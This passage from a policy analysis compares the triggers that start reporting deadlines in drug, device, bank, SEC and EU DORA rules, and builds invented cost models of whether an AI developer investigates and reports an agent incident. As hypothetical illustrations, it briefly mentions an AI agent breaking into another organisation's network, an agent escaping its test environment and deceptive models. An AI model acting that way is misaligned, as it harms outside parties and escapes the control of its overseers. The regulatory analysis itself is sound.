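Article 87 of EU Regulation 2017/745 requires a medical device manufacturer to report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between the device and the incident, or establishes that one is "reasonably possible". The report is due no later than 15 days after the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health and two days for a serious public health threat. A manufacturer that is still unsure whether the incident is reportable when the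 time runs out must report it anyway. Article 73 of the EU AI Act closely follows these time limits but has no equivalent rule for unsure companies.

The table shows how the main rules apply to the hypothetical firm, assuming that the day 10 alert contained the four items and that the day 14 evidence was the first to suggest a causal link.

| Rule | What the firm must judge about cause | Window | Report due |
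|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous drug report | Nothing | 15 days from receipt | Day 25 |
| US drug trial, serious reaction | Whether causation is a reasonable possibility | 15 days from determination | Day 55 |
| US device, serious injury | Whether the information reasonably suggests that the device may have contributed | 30 days from awareness | Day 44 |
| EU device, serious incident | Whether a causal link is reasonably possible | Immediately, with an outer limit of 15 days from awareness | Day 14, or day 25 if doubt remains |

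### How late the reports arrive

A low threshold for reporting doesn't guarantee a prompt report. In *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) studied 1.6 million reports subject to the 15-day deadline that drug companies had sent to the FDA between 2004 and June 2014. Companies missed the deadline in 9.94% of cases, including more than 40,000 that involved a death, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. Almost 40,000 reports took longer than six months, according to Andrews (2015) in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*.

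Companies were more likely to report late when a patient had died. They were on time with about 90% of reports that didn't involve a death and 88% of those that did. The difference is small, but it remained after the researchers accounted for the patient's age, sex and weight, the other drugs prescribed, who reported the event, and whether the report was on paper. The researchers accepted that companies might spend longer verifying a death, but the rule allows no extra time for that, and verification is a poor explanation for a six-month delay.

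The true figure may be higher, because the study relied on dates supplied by the companies. A company can hide a late report by recording a later date of receipt, or avoid the 15-day deadline by classifying the event as not serious. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices, according to Andrews. Removing the causal judgement from the trigger still left companies to judge whether an event was serious and when they had heard of it.

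Enforcement was also weak. Rita Redberg, then editor of the journal that published the study, pointed out that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. The researchers' preferred remedy was for doctors and patients to report directly to the FDA, which avoids any delay by the company. In 2013, only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports came that way.

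Ten years later, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) did a similar study of devices, *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*. For each of 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022, they measured the time from the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event to the date the FDA received the report.

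| Time to report | Number of reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, puts the number of reports that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million. That total includes the reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000, or 13.5%, were proven late. The missing dates also matter, because nobody can enforce a deadline without knowing when the reporting period began.

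Two-thirds of the proven late reports came after more than 180 days, so most would still have been late under a somewhat longer deadline. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests a problem at particular companies more than a deadline the industry couldn't meet. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

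About 7% of the device reports involving a death were demonstrably late, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions, a different pattern from the one seen with drugs. The researchers couldn't establish why manufacturers reported late or whether the delays had harmed anyone. The two studies can't show which trigger works better, because they cover different products, reporting windows and periods. They do show that regulators and outsiders can measure lateness when each report carries a date of receipt. If the reporting window had opened only when the company made its determination, the same reports might all have counted as on time.

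### Banks: reason to suspect

American banks must tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, about transactions that may involve crime. This duty is separate from the 36-hour rule for banks' computer incidents. A bank files a suspicious activity report when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves the proceeds of crime, is an attempt to evade the reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose. It doesn't have to identify or prove the crime. As under the Illinois AI law, the facts a bank has can meet the test, but the standard for banks is lower.

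A bank must file a report within 30 days of its "initial detection" of facts that may justify one. If it hasn't identified a suspect, it has up to 60 days from detection. For urgent matters, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also telephone the authorities immediately.

In the US bank supervisors' examination manual, "initial detection" occurs when a bank, after a review, knows or has reason to suspect that the activity is reportable, rather than when software flags a transaction. The manual recommends an expeditious review but sets no number of days for it. The hypothetical firm, alerted on day 10 and with reasonable grounds by day 14 at the latest, would have to file by day 44. If its staff had left the alert in a queue for two months, an examiner could criticise the delay but would have to argue about when the firm had reason to suspect anything.

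Under the supervisors' reading, banks don't report most alerts. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, surveyed 19 banks and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Even so, financial firms of all kinds filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, or more than 12,000 a day. In 1997 the total was below 100,000.

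Two legal protections make it easier for a bank to file a report on a suspicion. The bank is forbidden to tell the customer about the report, and the customer can't successfully sue the bank for filing it. A needless report therefore takes little more than some staff time, while failing to file a required one can lead to a large fine.

### Crying wolf

Előd Takáts, an economist then at the International Monetary Fund, modelled the effect of this imbalance in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). In his model, a bank monitors transactions and judges how likely each is to be money laundering. The government sees the bank's reports but not these judgments, and it uses the reports to choose what to investigate. It fines the bank if an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering, but not for a false alarm.

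A simplified example shows what happens as the fine rises. Suppose each report costs the bank $1,000 to prepare. The bank will file a report whenever the probability of laundering, multiplied by the fine, exceeds $1,000. Its software has flagged 10,000 transactions: 100 have a 50% chance of being laundering, 900 have a 10% chance, and 9,000 have a 1% chance. The government has enough staff to investigate 100 reports, and all the reports look alike.

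| Fine for silence | Bank reports if the probability exceeds | Reports filed | Laundering among them | Cases found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 140 | 14 |
| $200,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 230 | About 2 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports every flagged transaction, and the government receives more true cases than it does with lower fines. But it finds only about two of them, because the bank no longer tells it which transactions looked much worse than others. The government could do as well by picking at random from the software's list.

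Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $3,000 would raise the bank's cost per report to $4,000. With a fine of $20,000, the bank would report only transactions with more than a 20% chance of being laundering, and the government would find 50 cases again. Unlike simply cutting the fine, a fee leaves the bank with a strong reason to monitor its customers. But it would be hard to defend politically, because banks would be paying to report crime.

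Takáts found some support for the model in US figures from the years around the Patriot Act of 2001, when fines and reports both rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell. However, prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001. The model also understates how useful reports are. Investigators can search FinCEN's database by name, so a weak report may become valuable when it matches a strong one from another bank, much as a single drug report is more informative when read with others.

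As in the model, the AI laws penalise missing reports but not needless ones. But they cover far fewer companies than the banking rules, and an authority that receives a vague report can ask the developer for its actual view. The risk of excessive reporting would be greater if every automated alert counted as a suspicion.

In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators tried to reduce defensive reporting by issuing answers to common questions. A cash transaction close to $10,000, the level above which banks must report cash automatically, does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. Banks don't have to carry out a separate review of a customer after filing a report merely to see whether the activity has continued, and they don't have to document a decision not to file. This last answer reduces the work involved in not filing, but it removes some of the evidence an examiner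 would need to work out when a bank first had reason to suspect. The agencies did not change the fines, the standard of suspicion or the 30-day window.

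## Determination: listed companies and bank computer incidents

An American bank must report a suspicious transaction without proving that the customer did anything wrong, but its deadline for reporting a computer failure starts to run only when the bank concludes that the failure meets the legal definition. US listed companies have a similar rule for telling investors about cyberattacks, and EU financial firms have one that adds a partial outer time limit. The American regulators considered and rejected other triggers, and their reasons make up most of the case for letting a firm reach its own conclusion first.

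### Four business days from a decision

A US listed company announces important news between its regular reports by filing a public Form 8-K. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, added Item 1.05 to the form to cover cyber incidents. A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is *material* (SEC, 2023). Information is material if there is a good chance that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder making an investment decision. Lost revenue counts, and damage to the company's reputation or the prospect of lawsuits may also count.

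The filing describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. If some of this is still unknown, the company must say so and amend the filing later.

The SEC chose determination over discovery to keep the filings focused on material incidents, according to Mondaq's account of the 2022 proposal. Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, pointed out in *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2023) that some companies may face cyberattacks every day, and that a company often can't tell on the day it discovers an incident whether it is material. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* notes that the dates of discovery and determination may coincide. For example, a manufacturer that finds every factory shut down by ransomware would have little doubt that the incident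 is material.

The SEC thought four business days after the determination would be enough, because a company normally has to estimate what an incident will cost to decide whether it is material, and that estimate is most of what the filing must contain. It expected few companies to have to file less than a week after discovery, because most would need time to decide. The hypothetical firm, which reached its determination on day 40, would have to file by day 44, or by day 46 if a weekend fell in between.

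Many companies wanted the clock to start even later. They often suggested starting it once the company had contained the attack, so that the filing wouldn't alert the intruder. The SEC accepted that some risk of this would remain, but it thought investors' need for the information outweighed that risk. The filing also doesn't have to include technical details that would help an attacker. Other commenters wanted a numerical threshold, such as a cost above a set share of revenue. The SEC refused because a theft of customer data can matter a great deal to investors without meeting any financial threshold.

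A company can delay disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that disclosing the incident would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delays can total up to 120 days, but only a risk to national security can justify the last 60.

### What the SEC called unreasonable delay

The rule also requires a company to make its determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, because a company that never decided would never have to file. The wording in the 2022 proposal was "as soon as reasonably practicable". Several commenters objected that this would push companies into deciding before they had enough information, and others found it too vague to follow. The SEC softened the wording in response and set no number of days, as Gerding confirmed.

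The SEC gave two examples of unreasonable delay:

- A board committee is responsible for the decision, and the company deliberately puts off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene.
- A company changes its incident procedures to support a later decision, for instance by extending its deadlines for assessing severity or changing the criteria for telling senior managers.

It also warned companies against waiting for complete information when they already know enough to decide. If intruders have taken a large quantity of especially important data, the company may be able to tell that the incident is material long before it knows exactly what they took.

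Both examples compare a company with its own normal practice. The SEC added that following normal internal practices would be enough to show good faith. A company that slows down during an incident is therefore in a worse position under the rule than one whose procedures were always slow, even if investors wait just as long for the news.

When an incident is on a contractor's systems, the company must still disclose it if it is material, but the company generally doesn't have to make inquiries beyond its regular channels of communication with the contractor. If the contractor is slow to explain what happened, the inquiry lag grows without any obvious fault by the company.

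The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) thought the proposed trigger gave companies more flexibility over "when (if ever)" they had to disclose an incident, but would require them to keep reassessing an unclear incident as their investigation went on. The firm advised clients to document that analysis carefully so that the date of any decision would be clear. This record could protect a company, but it could also be used against it, for example if minutes showed that executives had most of the facts on day 14 and the company did not decide until day 40.

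### Telling investors before deciding

After the rule took effect, some companies reported incidents under Item 1.05 that they described as immaterial or hadn't finished assessing, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Additional Guidance Relating to Cybersecurity Incident*. A cautious company might well rather file too early than argue later about when it should have decided. But investors could no longer assume that an incident reported under Item 1.05 was serious.

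*Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, May 2024) encouraged companies that disclose an incident before determining that it is material to use an item of Form 8-K other than Item 1.05, such as Item 8.01, which companies can use for voluntary disclosures. A company that files early must still decide whether the incident is material without unreasonable delay. If it determines that the incident is material, it must file again under Item 1.05 within four business days. The guidance is a staff statement with no legal force.

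Gerding also dealt with incidents so large that a company can determine they are material before it can estimate their effects. The company should report these under Item 1.05 straight away and add the effects in an amendment.

Because companies disclose incidents under two items, it is harder to tell from the filings how quickly they report. Someone who timed only the Item 1.05 filings would count a company as slow even if it had told investors weeks earlier under Item 8.01. The filings also may not give the date of discovery. The SEC had proposed making companies state when they discovered an incident, but one commenter argued that this would cause confusion when a company had detected an incident long ago and only recently learned the fact that made it material. The final rule instead requires companies to describe the material aspects of the incident's "timing". If one company takes three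 days to decide that an incident is material and another takes 60, both can file four business days after deciding, and a reader may be unable to tell which took longer.

On 13 January 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins announced a review of Regulation S-K, the main body of rules on what listed companies disclose (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Five banking and securities trade associations replied on 10 April, when Item 1.05 was still in force. According to freewritings.law, they asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and a related requirement for annual cybersecurity disclosures, or else to narrow both and add legal protection for forward-looking statements. The groups had already petitioned for changes in May 2025, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

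### Banks: 36 hours, and no form to fill in

US banks have a separate duty to report serious computer failures to their federal supervisor as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that a "notification incident" has occurred. The three main federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) jointly issued the rule, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). Banks have had to comply since May 2022.

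A notification incident is one that has materially disrupted a bank's operations or is reasonably likely to do so. The disruption must affect services to a material portion of customers, a business line whose failure would cost the bank a material amount, or operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability. It counts whatever its cause, whether a failed software upgrade that locks out customers and staff across the bank or a ransomware attack on the bank's core system.

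The regulators proposed an earlier trigger in 2020 and published it in January 2021. FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) quotes the proposal, which would have required a bank to give notice within 36 hours of when it "believes in good faith that the incident occurred". The final rule kept the 36-hour limit but changed almost all of the surrounding terms.

| Part of the test | Proposal | Final rule |
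|---|---|---|
| Harm to the computer system or its data | Actual or potential harm, or a breach of security policies | Actual harm |
| Effect on the bank | *Could* materially disrupt, degrade or impair it | Has materially disrupted or degraded it, or is *reasonably likely* to |
| The bank's state of mind | Believes in good faith | Determines |

The regulators received 35 comments. Some banks liked the good-faith test because a bank that sincerely thought an outage was minor would have no duty to report it, even if the bank was wrong. Critics found the test unclear and subjective. They wanted the test to be a determination or "a reasonable basis to conclude" that an incident had occurred, which would have been close to reasonable belief. One supporter of good faith warned that a reasonable-belief standard would invite others to second-guess decisions that banks had to make quickly, without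 all the facts.

The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC agreed that good faith was "too subjective and imprecise" and chose determination instead. The change did not obviously make the test more objective, since a determination is also the bank's own conclusion, but it did make the starting date easier to identify.

The change of trigger may have mattered less than it seems, because the regulators had already explained when they published the proposal that the 36 hours would start once a bank had determined that a notification incident had occurred. Two commenters asked them to say so in the rule itself. The changes in the other two rows of the table probably did more to reduce the number of reports. Under the proposal, a bank that found malicious software on one server might have had to report it because the software *could* have spread to the payment system. The final rule requires a report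 only if serious disruption is reasonably likely.

The regulators anticipated that a bank would take "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of a computer problem to decide whether it was a notification incident, for example if the problem occurred outside business hours. The 36 hours would begin only once the bank decided that it was. The regulators didn't specify how long a reasonable time is, and the notification requirement sets no deadline for the decision.

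Nixon Peabody's *What banks should know about deadline for reporting computer security incidents* (2022) says that the word "determines" potentially gives banks some extra time compared with the GDPR, whose 72-hour deadline runs from awareness. The law firm also notes that this leeway is limited, since the regulators encourage a bank in doubt to contact its supervisor.

A bank risks little by deciding that an incident requires notice. It can notify its regulator by email or telephone, and need only say that a notification incident has occurred. The regulators' confidentiality rules cover the notice, and the regulators generally don't expect to take action against a bank that reports by mistake. They thought 36 hours was enough because the notice requires no analysis. By the same reasoning, a bank could send the notice before it had finished deciding whether one was required. The regulators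 could have made this early notice mandatory, but they chose to encourage it instead.

Companies that run computer services for banks must alert affected banks as soon as possible after determining that an incident has disrupted a service, or is reasonably likely to disrupt it, for four hours or more. The bank then makes its own determination, so two determinations may be needed before the supervisor learns of the incident.

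New York's financial regulator has also used a determination trigger. Its cybersecurity rule, as quoted by the federal agencies, required notice within 72 hours "from a determination that a cybersecurity event has occurred". New York's AI law uses almost the same words for one of its two triggers, and the office that will receive the AI reports belongs to the same department. The legislature may have adapted the older rule and added reasonable belief as an alternative, which would explain the "or" between the triggers. The similar wording doesn't prove this, or settle which deadline governs.

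### DORA: four hours, with a limit that can disappear

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer incidents at banks, trading venues and other financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a firm to send its initial notice within four hours of classifying an incident as "major", and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notice, and a final report with the root causes is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

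The 24-hour limit looks like a strict cap on the firm's deliberations, but it has a large exception. If the firm hasn't classified the incident as major within 24 hours and does so later, only the four-hour deadline applies. Suppose a bank becomes aware of an incident at 9 am on Monday:

- If it classifies the incident as major at 10 am on Monday, its notice is due at 2 pm that day.
- If it classifies the incident at 8 am on Tuesday, its notice is due at 9 am, an hour later.
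- If it classifies the incident at 10 am on Tuesday, its notice is due at 2 pm.
- If it classifies the incident three weeks later, it still has four hours from that moment.

The exception has a sensible purpose, since some incidents look minor on the first day and then grow. But the regulation sets no deadline for classifying an incident, so the limit applies only to firms that classify quickly. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a firmer limit, because its 15 days run from awareness even if the provider has established nothing about the cause.

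The next table applies the three rules to the hypothetical firm, assuming that the alert on day 10 made it aware of the incident and that its determination on day 40 also served as its classification.

| Rule | Time allowed after the determination | Limit on the inquiry | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| US listed companies, Item 1.05 | 4 business days | No unreasonable delay after discovery | Day 44 to 46 |
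| US banks | 36 hours | No fixed limit; the regulators anticipate a reasonable time | Day 41 or 42 |
| EU financial firms, DORA | 4 hours | 24 hours from awareness, but only if the firm classifies the incident within that time | Day 40 |

DORA's four-hour window is the shortest of any rule discussed so far that depends on the firm's own conclusion. Even so, this firm's notice under DORA is due 23 days later than under Illinois's rule, which allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. If the firm had classified the incident on the day of the alert, its DORA notice would have been due by day 11.

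Under DORA, supervisors can see the delay because the initial notice must state the date and time of detection and the criteria that made the incident major. A supervisor who receives a notice on day 40 about an incident the firm detected on day 10 can ask what happened in between. Readers of an Item 1.05 filing may not have the detection date.

### Turning a judgement into a measurement

A firm classifies an incident under DORA by comparing it with the criteria and materiality thresholds in a separate Commission regulation of 2024.

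Suppose, with invented figures, that one threshold is 10% of a bank's customers, and the payment app of a bank with two million customers starts to fail. The bank's records show 190,000 customers locked out at 9:40 am and 205,000 at 10:15 am, so it crossed the 200,000 threshold between those times. A supervisor with the same records would reach the same answer. Under the SEC's test, two sensible executives could still disagree after a week about whether a reasonable shareholder would consider the incident important.

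The American bank rule falls between the two. It relies on words such as "material", but the regulators' examples include an attack that blocks customers' access to their accounts for more than four hours. The regulators also let the largest banks use the lists of core business lines already in their plans in case of failure, which leaves those banks less to decide during an outage.

An incident just below a threshold may be more harmful than one just above it, which is why the SEC declined to use thresholds. The firm may also lack the number it needs. If the attack has destroyed the access records, the firm has to estimate how many customers were affected, which again requires judgement. A threshold also has no effect until someone does the count.

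The American AI laws set no numerical threshold for when deception "materially" increases catastrophic risk, so a developer deciding whether its model's behaviour qualifies is more like an executive applying the SEC's test than a bank counting locked-out customers.

### The case for waiting

Most computer problems turn out to be minor, but a firm usually has to investigate to learn which ones. A company might investigate 200 suspicious events a year and find that two are material. If the clock started at discovery and each inquiry outlasted the reporting window, the company would publish 200 announcements, and its investors would have to guess which two mattered. If the clock started only when the company determined that an event was material, it would publish two. The company also knows its own systems and business better than a regulator does. American bank regulators relied on this when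 they described banks as well placed to judge an incident's likely damage.

Mistaken public reports can also cost investors money. If a company announces a possible breach, its shares may fall, and a pension fund that sells at the lower price doesn't get its money back when the company later finds that nothing happened. Commenters warned the SEC that this could happen even with a determination trigger, because an incident can look material at first and turn out not to be. A discovery trigger would make mistaken announcements far more common.

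The SEC's answer to those commenters limits this argument. Share prices are also wrong while a company stays silent about a real incident, and people who know about it can profit by trading before the announcement. The SEC thought delaying disclosure further would cause far more mispricing than the occasional false alarm. The danger of market-moving guesses is therefore a good reason to wait for an answer, but not to take a long time reaching one. This danger also applies only to public reports, since a bank's telephone call to its supervisor doesn't move share prices and a confidential report to California's emergency office wouldn't either.

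A firm's staff also have limited attention in the first hours of an incident. Lawyers drafting a report then would have to keep questioning the responders, because the facts change by the hour. One commenter on the bank rule wanted the clock to start only after the bank had finished its urgent measures to end the threat. Starting the clock at determination gives responders some of that time. The benefit is largest when the report is long, since deciding whether to send a two-line email can take longer than writing it.

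Lawyers value the determination trigger because it sets a clear date. A firm that makes its determination at 3 pm on Tuesday and records it knows when its report is due. Under a reasonable-belief test, the firm may learn its deadline only afterwards, when a regulator who knows how the incident ended argues that the facts had been sufficient since the previous Thursday. On that Thursday, the firm's staff had dozens of other leads, most of which went nowhere, so the important one was less obvious than it looks in hindsight.

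A company can warn others early even if its formal report comes later. The SEC told companies that they could alert similar companies and the authorities immediately after discovering an incident, and that doing so would not in itself amount to a determination. In a well-run system, companies would send the warning privately on the first day and file a considered report later. But the warning is voluntary, so this depends on companies choosing to give it.

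All of this assumes that the firm wants to know what happened, and that it will begin an inquiry without outside pressure, put capable people on it, and accept a conclusion that will cost it money. The SEC relied on this assumption without stating it when commenters suggested banning insiders from trading shares while a company assessed an incident. The SEC thought the risk of insider trading was low because little time would pass between a material incident and its disclosure, but the four-business-day deadline starts only once the company has decided that the incident is material.

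The assumption is often safe for a bank. When customers can't reach their accounts, the bank has to find the fault to restore the service, and those customers will complain to the supervisor if the bank doesn't report the incident first. An AI developer whose agent has broken into another organisation's network may have nothing to repair, because its own service still works and the damage is on someone else's machines. For that developer, the most immediate result of finishing the inquiry may be a duty to report the incident.

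## Whether a determination trigger rewards slow investigation

If finishing an inquiry creates a duty to report, a firm may prefer not to finish it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reporting an incident is costly to the firm.
2. The duty to report starts only when the firm concludes that the incident qualifies.
3. The firm controls how quickly it reaches that conclusion.
4. The firm therefore gains by concluding late, or never.

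A firm doesn't necessarily gain by investigating slowly, because the fault may get worse or someone outside the firm may reveal it before the inquiry ends. Whether the firm gains depends on how these risks compare with the burden of reporting.

### How well the premises hold

Reporting can be expensive. When the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, it discovered that beer spilled during manufacturing was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's disclosure. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), an economic analysis of firms that check their own compliance, the department would never have known of the violations otherwise.

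AI developers have other reasons to be reluctant. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, says that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Arnold and Llerena add in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that while reporting remains largely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

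Lawmakers can make reporting less risky for those who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests that Article 73 of the EU AI Act could borrow European aviation's protections for people who report. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured safe harbours, which would shield companies from some liability for what they disclose.

The second premise is true of the American bank rule, but only partly true of the rule for listed companies, because they must decide without unreasonable delay. Under Illinois's reasonable-belief test, an AI developer can gain time by not collecting more facts, though not by declining to draw a conclusion from the facts it has.

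A firm has considerable control over the pace of an inquiry because it chooses how many engineers to assign, how far back they search and who has the authority to decide. General Motors, for example, took years to conclude that its faulty ignition switches were a safety defect. The EU AI Act limits this freedom by requiring providers to investigate after an incident, but it doesn't specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

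Firms also influence what records an inquiry leaves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, warns that after an incident, companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this in cyber insurance and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers in safety-critical fields have an incentive to suppress written records of danger unless the law requires them. Without such records, it is hard to show when a firm could have reached its conclusion.

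People within a firm may also have different interests. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a model in which a manager decides whether to commit a crime and the board then decides whether to investigate. An AI developer may be similarly divided between engineers who want to know what their model did and executives who would have to answer for it.

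### A model of one anomaly

Suppose a monitoring tool flags something odd in an AI agent's logs, and the firm must decide whether to investigate. The following figures are invented and are given as multiples of the cost of one investigation.

- The anomaly is a reportable incident with probability *p* = 0.2.
- Investigating it costs *c* = 1.
- A report costs *R* = 10, including staff time, official scrutiny and damage to the firm's reputation.
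- If the incident is real, early repair is worth *B* = 8 to the firm.
- If the incident is real and the firm hasn't examined it, outsiders expose it with probability *s* = 0.3.
- Exposure costs the firm *S* = 20.

Under a determination trigger, a firm that investigates pays 1. In one case out of five it finds a real incident, gains 8 from the repair and pays 10 to report. It also avoids the risk of exposure. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only if:

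**pB + psS > c + pR**

The left side is 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8 and the right side is 1 + 2 = 3, so the firm does not investigate the anomaly.

If a suspicion is enough to oblige the firm to report, the firm spends the 10 whether or not it investigates. The model assumes that outsiders have nothing left to expose, because the authority knows about the anomaly. The firm's decision now depends only on whether the expected value of the repair exceeds the cost of investigating, *pB* > *c*. Since 1.6 is greater than 1, the firm investigates.

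This result depends on what happens after the first report. Confirming an incident may bring a longer report, harder questions and worse publicity, which together add a further cost *R₂*. The firm then investigates only if *pB* > *c* + *pR₂*, which requires *R₂* to be below 3.

| Rule | Gain from investigating | Cost of investigating | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 2.8 | 1 | Investigates, repairs the fault and tells nobody |
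| Determination | 2.8 | 3 | Leaves the anomaly alone |
| Suspicion, no further cost on confirmation | 1.6 | 1 | Reports and investigates |
| Suspicion, further cost of 5 on confirmation | 1.6 | 2 | Reports but does not investigate |

If most of the harm to a firm's reputation comes from confirming an incident, an early trigger alone won't make the firm investigate whether one occurred. But it does let the authority know about a possible incident and ask about it, which puts pressure on the firm that the model leaves out.

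The determination result is also close. Changing any one of these figures would be enough to make the firm investigate:

- a chance of exposure above 35%, instead of 30%;
- a repair worth more than 9, instead of 8;
- a loss from exposure above about 23.3, instead of 20;
- a report costing less than 9, instead of 10;
- a chance above 25% that the anomaly is reportable, instead of 20%.

The last of these matters most for the delay argument. With these costs, a determination trigger discourages the firm from following weak leads but not strong ones. If a report cost 13 or more, the trigger would discourage the firm from following any lead, however strong.

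In the model, never reporting an incident also seems more tempting than reporting it late. At an interest rate of 10% a year, putting off a cost of 10 by a month saves less than 0.1. A delay is worth more if it lasts until after a product launch or a sale of shares, or if the evidence disappears in the meantime. Some late reporting has other causes, since drug and device makers often reported late even when the deadline ran from when they received the information.

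### Repairing the fault without deciding what it was

In the model so far, an investigation is one step that ends in a legal conclusion. In practice, engineers can often find and repair a fault without anyone deciding whether it meets a statutory definition. A developer could fix the flaw that let an agent leave its test environment without deciding whether the agent's behaviour "materially" increased catastrophic risk. It would then gain the 8 from the repair without losing the 10 from a report.

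A determination trigger is weakest here, because the firm has the facts and can stay silent by not classifying them. Under Illinois's test, what the engineers learned could be enough to start the reporting period, but a firm that expects this has a reason not to send them. At a 20% chance of a reportable incident, the facts probably don't yet support a reasonable belief, so the firm again compares 2.8 with 3.

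A reasonable-belief trigger prevents a firm from withholding what it already knows, but it can still discourage the firm from investigating. A determination trigger may sometimes lead to more repairs, though the authority and other firms exposed to the same fault would not learn of them.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Economists have studied this problem since before the current reporting laws existed. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) found that strict liability leads firms to acquire the right amount of information about risk, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so it is better off knowing how to prevent accidents.

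However, as Pfaff and Sanchirico point out, Shavell's model assumes that investigating doesn't make a firm more likely to be caught. That assumption fails under a reporting duty, because a firm that finds a reportable incident must reveal it.

Insurance can further weaken the incentive to investigate. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a firm may prefer to stay uninformed if it can insure against both an accident and the possibility that it is a high-risk case. In the anomaly model, insurance that covered half the loss from exposure would reduce the gain from investigating from 2.8 to 2.2.

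Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. In an invented example, a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm earns 100 if customers know it is safe and 20 if they know it is dangerous. If the law requires disclosure and the firm hasn't tested the product, customers assume an average risk and the firm earns 55. Testing would raise its expected earnings from 55 to 60, so it won't pay for a test that costs 10.

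If disclosure is voluntary, customers are a little suspicious of silence, so a silent firm earns only 50. But a firm that tests can announce a good result, keep quiet about a bad one, and earn 75 on average. The same test is now worth 25, so the firm buys it.

Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, but leads them to gather less. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The "no duty to report" row in the table above also shows the effect on information gathering, since the firm investigates when it doesn't have to tell anyone what it finds.

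Their finding that a disclosure duty can discourage inquiry still applies to AI incidents, but their conclusion that a voluntary system would be better may not. That conclusion relies on firms publishing good news that helps customers choose, whereas an incident report is nearly always bad news. In their main model, customers also can't protect themselves, but a hospital warned about a rogue AI agent could change its passwords.

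Pfaff and Sanchirico's model comes closest to the problem of slow investigation, because a firm in it must look for a fault before repairing it. Looking also makes the firm easier to catch, for example by creating documents that an inspector can find.

Suppose a hidden fault will do 100 of harm and costs 80 to repair. The authority has a 50% chance of catching a firm that has investigated and a 25% chance of catching one that hasn't, and the fine is 200. A firm that has found the fault expects to pay 100 if it does nothing, so it makes the repair. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only 50, so it would rather risk the fine than pay for an investigation and the 80 repair, even though the repair would prevent 100 of harm.

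Their basic remedy is to fine a firm more if it didn't investigate. In this example, a fine of 400 for not looking would raise the expected cost of ignorance to 100. The authority can't easily see how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three indirect signs:

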